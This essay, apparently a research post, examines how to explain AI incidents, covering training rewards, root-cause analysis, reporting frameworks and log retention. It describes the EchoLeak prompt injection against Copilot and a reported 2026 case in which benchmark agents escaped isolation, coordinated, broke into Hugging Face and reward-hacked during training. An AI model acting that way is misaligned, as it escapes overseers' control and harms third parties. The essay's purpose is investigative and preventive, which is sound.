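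Christopher Hitchcock disagreed in 1999, arguing that a factor can help explain why one thing happened rather than another if it changes their relative probabilities. The update changed the odds of harmful reassurance against other replies from 4:96 to 12:88, so on his view it would partly explain even why the chatbot gave harmful reassurance rather than another reply. His view has some merit, since a gambler who asks why a die showed a six rather than a one may be satisfied to learn that someone had loaded it to favour sixes. But the lake chatbot was still about seven times as likely to give another reply, so the update is a rather weak answer to "Why not a warning?" Hitchcock's view also doesn't help with the comparison between the woman and the next user of the same version, because both faced the same probabilities.

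### The version that survives

The strong version is false. If a training signal made a harmful answer substantially more probable in a conversation and the model then gave that answer, the signal is part of why the harm happened, even though millions of other users had a model with the same training. Sober's argument doesn't support the strong version, because reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the answers.

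The weaker claim, that the training signal contributed to an incident, holds as long as the signal made the harmful answer more likely in that conversation. A rise in the average rate of harmful answers doesn't guarantee this. A developer who wants to tell an injured user that a reward contributed to her case should therefore run her conversation on a model trained without that reward.

The weak version also leaves less unexplained when the effect is larger. If the update had raised the rate of harmful reassurance from 4% to 98%, little would be left to explain about why the woman received it. We would instead need a special explanation for the 20 people in a thousand who got a different reply.

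## What does an investigation gain and lose by stopping at the tendency?

An investigator who accepts that a training signal contributed to an incident must still decide whether to look further. If she stops there, she can recommend a change to the training and move on to the next case. Looking further requires records of the particular conversation, which the developer may have deleted or may refuse to share.

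### From training to the act

Ezell and colleagues drew up a framework for investigating AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a company database. The framework covers system factors that make an agent prone to failure, contextual factors that trigger a failure, and cognitive errors, which come closest to the event. An agent may overlook an input, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly. These labels describe flaws in the agent's visible behaviour and don't imply that it thinks as people do.

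One of their examples is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential information. The system factor was software that neither filtered out the instructions nor blocked the reply, and the contextual factor was the email. The cognitive error can't be determined from public information. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden instructions from a user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. A developer would probably need different training to correct each error.

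Different records help to identify each kind of cause:

| Kind of cause | Records that help most |
|---|---|
| System factors | Training documentation, change logs for each version, the system prompt, logs from the software around the model |
| Contextual factors | The user's messages, retrieved material, the tools' versions, permissions and errors |
| Cognitive errors | The model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

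Records of the model's reasoning and actions can help identify system and contextual factors in an incident, although written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. An investigation that stops at the tendency needs far fewer of these records, because change logs and some test runs may be enough to show that an update made a behaviour more common.

### Latent conditions and active failures

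Ezell and colleagues borrow from accident research in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a pilot's error back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation. Much of this research builds on the work of the British psychologist James Reason, who in the 1990s distinguished active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are the errors and violations of people in direct contact with the system. Latent conditions are weaknesses, such as poor design or understaffing, that designers and managers create and that can go unnoticed for years until they combine with a local trigger.

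A reward that makes a chatbot flatter people is a latent condition in this sense. It does no harm in most conversations but becomes dangerous when someone asks about thin ice. The harmful reply is the active failure. Training probably explains more about a chatbot's mistake than an airline's staffing policy explains about a pilot's, because training produces the model that makes the error, while an airline doesn't build its pilots.

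Reason's distinction helped move blame away from the people nearest the accident. By 1997, though, he worried that the emphasis on remote causes had gone too far. Every organisation has latent conditions, so finding some after an accident doesn't explain why the accident happened there and not elsewhere. An investigator of chatbots has the same problem. Many developers train their models on people's approval, so she could find a reward for agreeableness behind a great many harmful replies and an even greater number of harmless ones.

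Other critics reject the search for a single "root cause". Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* that serious failures require several faults at once, so it is wrong to single one out. In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) found that hospitals tend to do this, but they also criticised hospitals for analysing incidents one at a time and so learning too little across them. A developer who attributes an incident to a reward and looks no further is open to Cook's objection, while an investigator who examines every bad reply separately, when one update produced most of them, repeats the hospitals' second mistake.

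### What the official forms ask about causes

How a company explains an incident may depend on what the regulator asks for. Sidhu and colleagues compared reporting frameworks from the European Commission, the OECD and CSET. The Commission's template starts with open questions, "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves the definitive root cause for a final report. This suits the short deadlines in the EU AI Act, which gives providers of high-risk systems ten days to report a death. But a developer could answer both questions with one sentence about a training reward.

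The OECD asks for more information at the start. Its framework distinguishes direct causes from contributing factors and offers categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. Reporters can also describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. CSET also proposes detailed categories and asks for documents such as model cards and datasheets. These documents describe a model or dataset in general, so they help more with tendencies than with a single conversation.

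The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, goes further for the most capable models. Ezell and colleagues quote its third draft, which required the chain of events behind a serious incident and a root cause analysis, and they note that the EU had not explained how to carry out such an analysis. The final version, published in July 2025, keeps both requirements. The analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguard failures. Signatories must also report related patterns, such as near misses. A developer that named only a training reward as the cause would not meet these requirements.

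The causal questions that Sidhu and colleagues describe don't cover how often the same input leads to harm, or whether an earlier version would have replied differently. An investigator who wants to know has to find out herself, and she may have little time. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt for no storage by default. A family that takes three months to find a chat history and hire a lawyer could therefore be too late to get the developer's own logs.

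Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it when an investigation needs more time. For riskier uses, such as helping people with financial decisions, they suggest storing logs longer even before anyone reports an incident. The AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months once those rules apply, but many ordinary chatbots aren't in that category. The Code of Practice requires signatories to keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, which doesn't help if the conversation was lost before anyone recognised the incident.

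### What stopping early gains

The strongest reason to stop at the tendency is that one correction can protect many people. Restoring the old version of the lake chatbot would prevent about 80 harmful replies for every thousand people who send the message, and the developer wouldn't need to know who they were. Learning what was unusual about the injured woman's morning might not protect anyone else.

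Developers can also test a claim about a tendency with relatively few messages. Sending about 180 to each version of the model would give them an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 12% at the usual significance level. If the rate stays at 12% after they remove the suspected reward, that reward was not the cause, or at least not the only cause.

Some harms are visible only as rates. Sidhu and colleagues mention systemic harms that look insignificant individually but become severe in aggregate. For instance, a recruitment model might reject slightly more women than equally qualified men while giving a plausible reason every time. An investigator who read the rejections one at a time could miss the pattern.

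Working with rates also protects privacy, because testers can measure them with invented messages. Real transcripts can contain medical details, confessions and information about other people. Removing the names isn't always enough. Sidhu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from pseudonymised data.

Reading a single transcript can also mislead. Suppose an investigator checks the conversation for 20 features, such as a joke or a spelling mistake, that each appear in 10% of all conversations and don't affect the reply. If the features occur independently, she has an 88% chance of finding at least one. Because she knows the conversation ended badly, she may use that feature to explain why, even though only the random draw made this user's outcome differ from the next user's.

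An investigator who looks for what made one case different will often end up with an explanation about the user. Every user of a model version gets the same weights, so the most distinctive parts of a transcript are usually what the person wrote. The investigator may settle on the user's persistence or state of mind, even if thousands of other people wrote similar things and came to no harm. A developer facing a lawsuit has an interest in that conclusion. Starting with the tendency makes it harder to overlook what the developer contributed to all of these conversations.

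### What it loses

An investigator who stops at the tendency can miss causes that a developer could easily remove. Ezell and colleagues relay an example of two accidents with the same autonomous vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. A database might record both as collisions caused by "distribution shift", meaning the vehicle met conditions unlike its training data. That label could be correct in both cases and still do little to help an engineer decide what to repair.

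The cause may also lie outside the model. For *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) studied more than 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database and identified six ways that harm comes about. One is errors, malfunctions and bias in the AI system. Others include misuse, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", an unintended result of deploying a system in a particular setting. She warns that measures aimed only at models could neglect oversight and integration especially. If a nurse accepts a chatbot's wrong dose because her hospital gives her 30 seconds to check it, training the chatbot to flatter users less will not give her more time.

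A fault in a model's answers can have a cause other than training. Bugs in Anthropic's serving systems made Claude's replies worse without changing its weights, and according to xAI, an unauthorised edit to a system prompt made Grok talk about South Africa. Someone who saw only the rise in bad replies could have mistaken either fault for a trained habit. The developer might then retrain the model and leave the fault in place. If the fault happened to disappear in the meantime, the developer would wrongly credit the retraining.

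Averages can also hide rare but severe harms. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, and a change to its training halves the rate of mild flattery from 12% to 6%. The same change raises the number of replies that encourage someone in a life-threatening plan from one a day to five. Flattering replies fall by 60,000 a day, so the change looks like a great success. A test of 10,000 typical conversations would have only about a 5% chance of including a dangerous reply.

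Investigators are more likely to discover them by following up individual complaints. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in cloud services for generative AI, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. The analysis covered production incidents of all kinds, so the share for dangerous advice could be quite different. But a company that answers every complaint by quoting its average rate would learn little from the people best placed to warn it.

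Stopping at the tendency also leaves open whether the correction would have prevented the harm that prompted the investigation. Suppose the injured woman's memory profile raised her risk of harmful reassurance to 40% with either version. Restoring the old version would still lower the average risk from 12% to 4%, but it would not have lowered hers. The developer could announce a fix that worked for most users but did nothing for people in her position.

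She also gets no answer to her own question, and how much that matters depends on the purpose of the investigation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine US industries and distinguishes reporting systems that aim at learning from those that aim at accountability. Few systems manage both, because people report more freely when they don't fear punishment. Individual cases can matter for learning as well as for accountability. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which has no power to regulate or fine the companies involved, investigates individual accidents to prevent further ones.

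A more basic problem with "training rewarded agreement" as an explanation of one reply is that the reply can't test it, because neither reassurance nor a warning would count against it. If the chatbot reassures the woman, one can say that the reward made this more likely, and if it warns her, that the reward never made reassurance certain.

Stating a rate only partly helps an investigator test a claim about training. A harmful reply chosen at random would be some evidence for a rate of 12% over a rate of 4%, because it is three times as likely at the higher rate. But the investigator chose her case because it ended in harm, so she would be looking at a harmful reply whichever rate was correct. To test the claim, she needs replies that she selected without knowing how they turned out.

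### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. Agents it meant to keep isolated communicated with one another, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then examined its training records, and outside researchers read the records of individual runs, so the incident has explanations based on both training and individual runs.

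The outside researchers came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They were working on the ExploitGym benchmark, but on many different tasks, with different budgets and starting times.

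Unlike the thousand lake conversations, the 1,200 runs are therefore not repetitions of one case. Agents in different runs also influenced one another by posting discoveries and giving each other assignments. If one agent persuaded a hundred others to attack, counting 101 separate decisions would exaggerate the evidence about the model's tendency.

The proportion of 700 in 1,200 also depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the board. But METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents active there for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. Being on the board at the right time evidently made a great difference, and an average over all runs of the model would hide this.

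OpenAI's technical report on the incident looks for the origin of the behaviour in training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a reward for the result. Reviews of the models' reasoning showed that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of these runs, agents also probed off-limits parts of their environment more and more often, and serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent.

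Explaining the behaviour by training incentives makes it much less surprising that so many agents cheated and cooperated. METR could not have supplied this explanation, because its investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The evidence is weaker on how much each reward contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison with a model trained without that reward.

OpenAI also looked beyond training to the agents' context, which made a very large difference. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. In later tests, the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products reduced the tendency to break into infrastructure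 by a factor of more than 100.

After reading roughly 1,300 transcripts, METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. Many agents had already decided that their tasks were impossible, and they had a way to produce the expected answers. But they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up any such check.

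A mistaken assumption about scoring thus seems to have motivated much of the attack, and nobody could have learned this from the rewards alone. This finding also suggests a correction that the training account doesn't. If OpenAI had told the agents how it scored their answers, they might have had less reason to attack Hugging Face, although they could then have cheated by submitting the answers they had.

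METR's interpretation also has weaknesses. The researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR reports that these analyses contained errors and sometimes described the agents too charitably. The researchers also couldn't run the main model again, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. They therefore couldn't measure how often an agent would have joined the attack without a particular message, although they could read what it had written before joining.

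In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a reader quotes a passage in which one agent refused to take part and called the activity malicious. If that agent was a copy of the main model, as most of the agents were, its training can't explain why it refused when the others joined in. An investigation would need to look at its task, the messages it had read and the random sampling of its output.

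Human decisions also contributed. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, an alert led staff to an earlier test in which agents were already using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In Hoffmann's terms, this looks like a failure of human oversight, which would have mattered just as much if the agents had learned to cheat in some other way.

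### When stopping is reasonable

METR's standard for a full investigation covers both the individual incident and the tendency behind it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, such an investigation examines how an agent's reasoning developed during an incident, whether the behaviour goes back to specific training runs, and whether the planned corrections would address the causes. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. Investigators can't spend that long on every bad reply, so they need a way to decide which cases deserve it.

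An investigation can reasonably stop at the tendency if further work on the case is unlikely to change what anyone does or is owed. The possible harm has to be small, because if it is serious, an explanation of the individual incident will matter to the person affected even if it is no use to anyone else. Investigators also need to separate the effect of training from that of other changes, for example by running both versions of the model on the same inputs with the same system prompt. The correction should lower the failure rate in conversations like the one that went wrong, as well as on average.

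The case of OpenAI's goblins meets these conditions reasonably well. A user who gets an unwanted goblin metaphor has lost almost nothing and is unlikely to want an inquiry. The company could remove the reward and count the words again without needing to establish why a goblin appeared in one person's recipe and not in another's.

A death meets almost none of the conditions for stopping at the tendency. The family has a strong claim to know what happened to this person, and a court may need to decide that question. The conversations may have gone on for months and involved stored memories, so a rate measured on short test messages could differ greatly from the risk this user faced. The developer should still correct a dangerous tendency without waiting for the investigation to finish. But it should first save the old weights, the system prompt and the complete logs, because the correction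 could otherwise destroy the evidence.

The investigator can then check for deployment faults, failed safeguards and warnings that staff missed, and replay the conversation from several points on both the old and the corrected version of the model. If the corrected version gives the harmful reply almost as often as the old one, the developer has not yet fixed what went wrong in this case. If the reply is rare on both versions, and nothing in the records makes it more likely, she has a good reason to stop. Rereading the transcript would mostly give her more chances to mistake a random result for a pattern.
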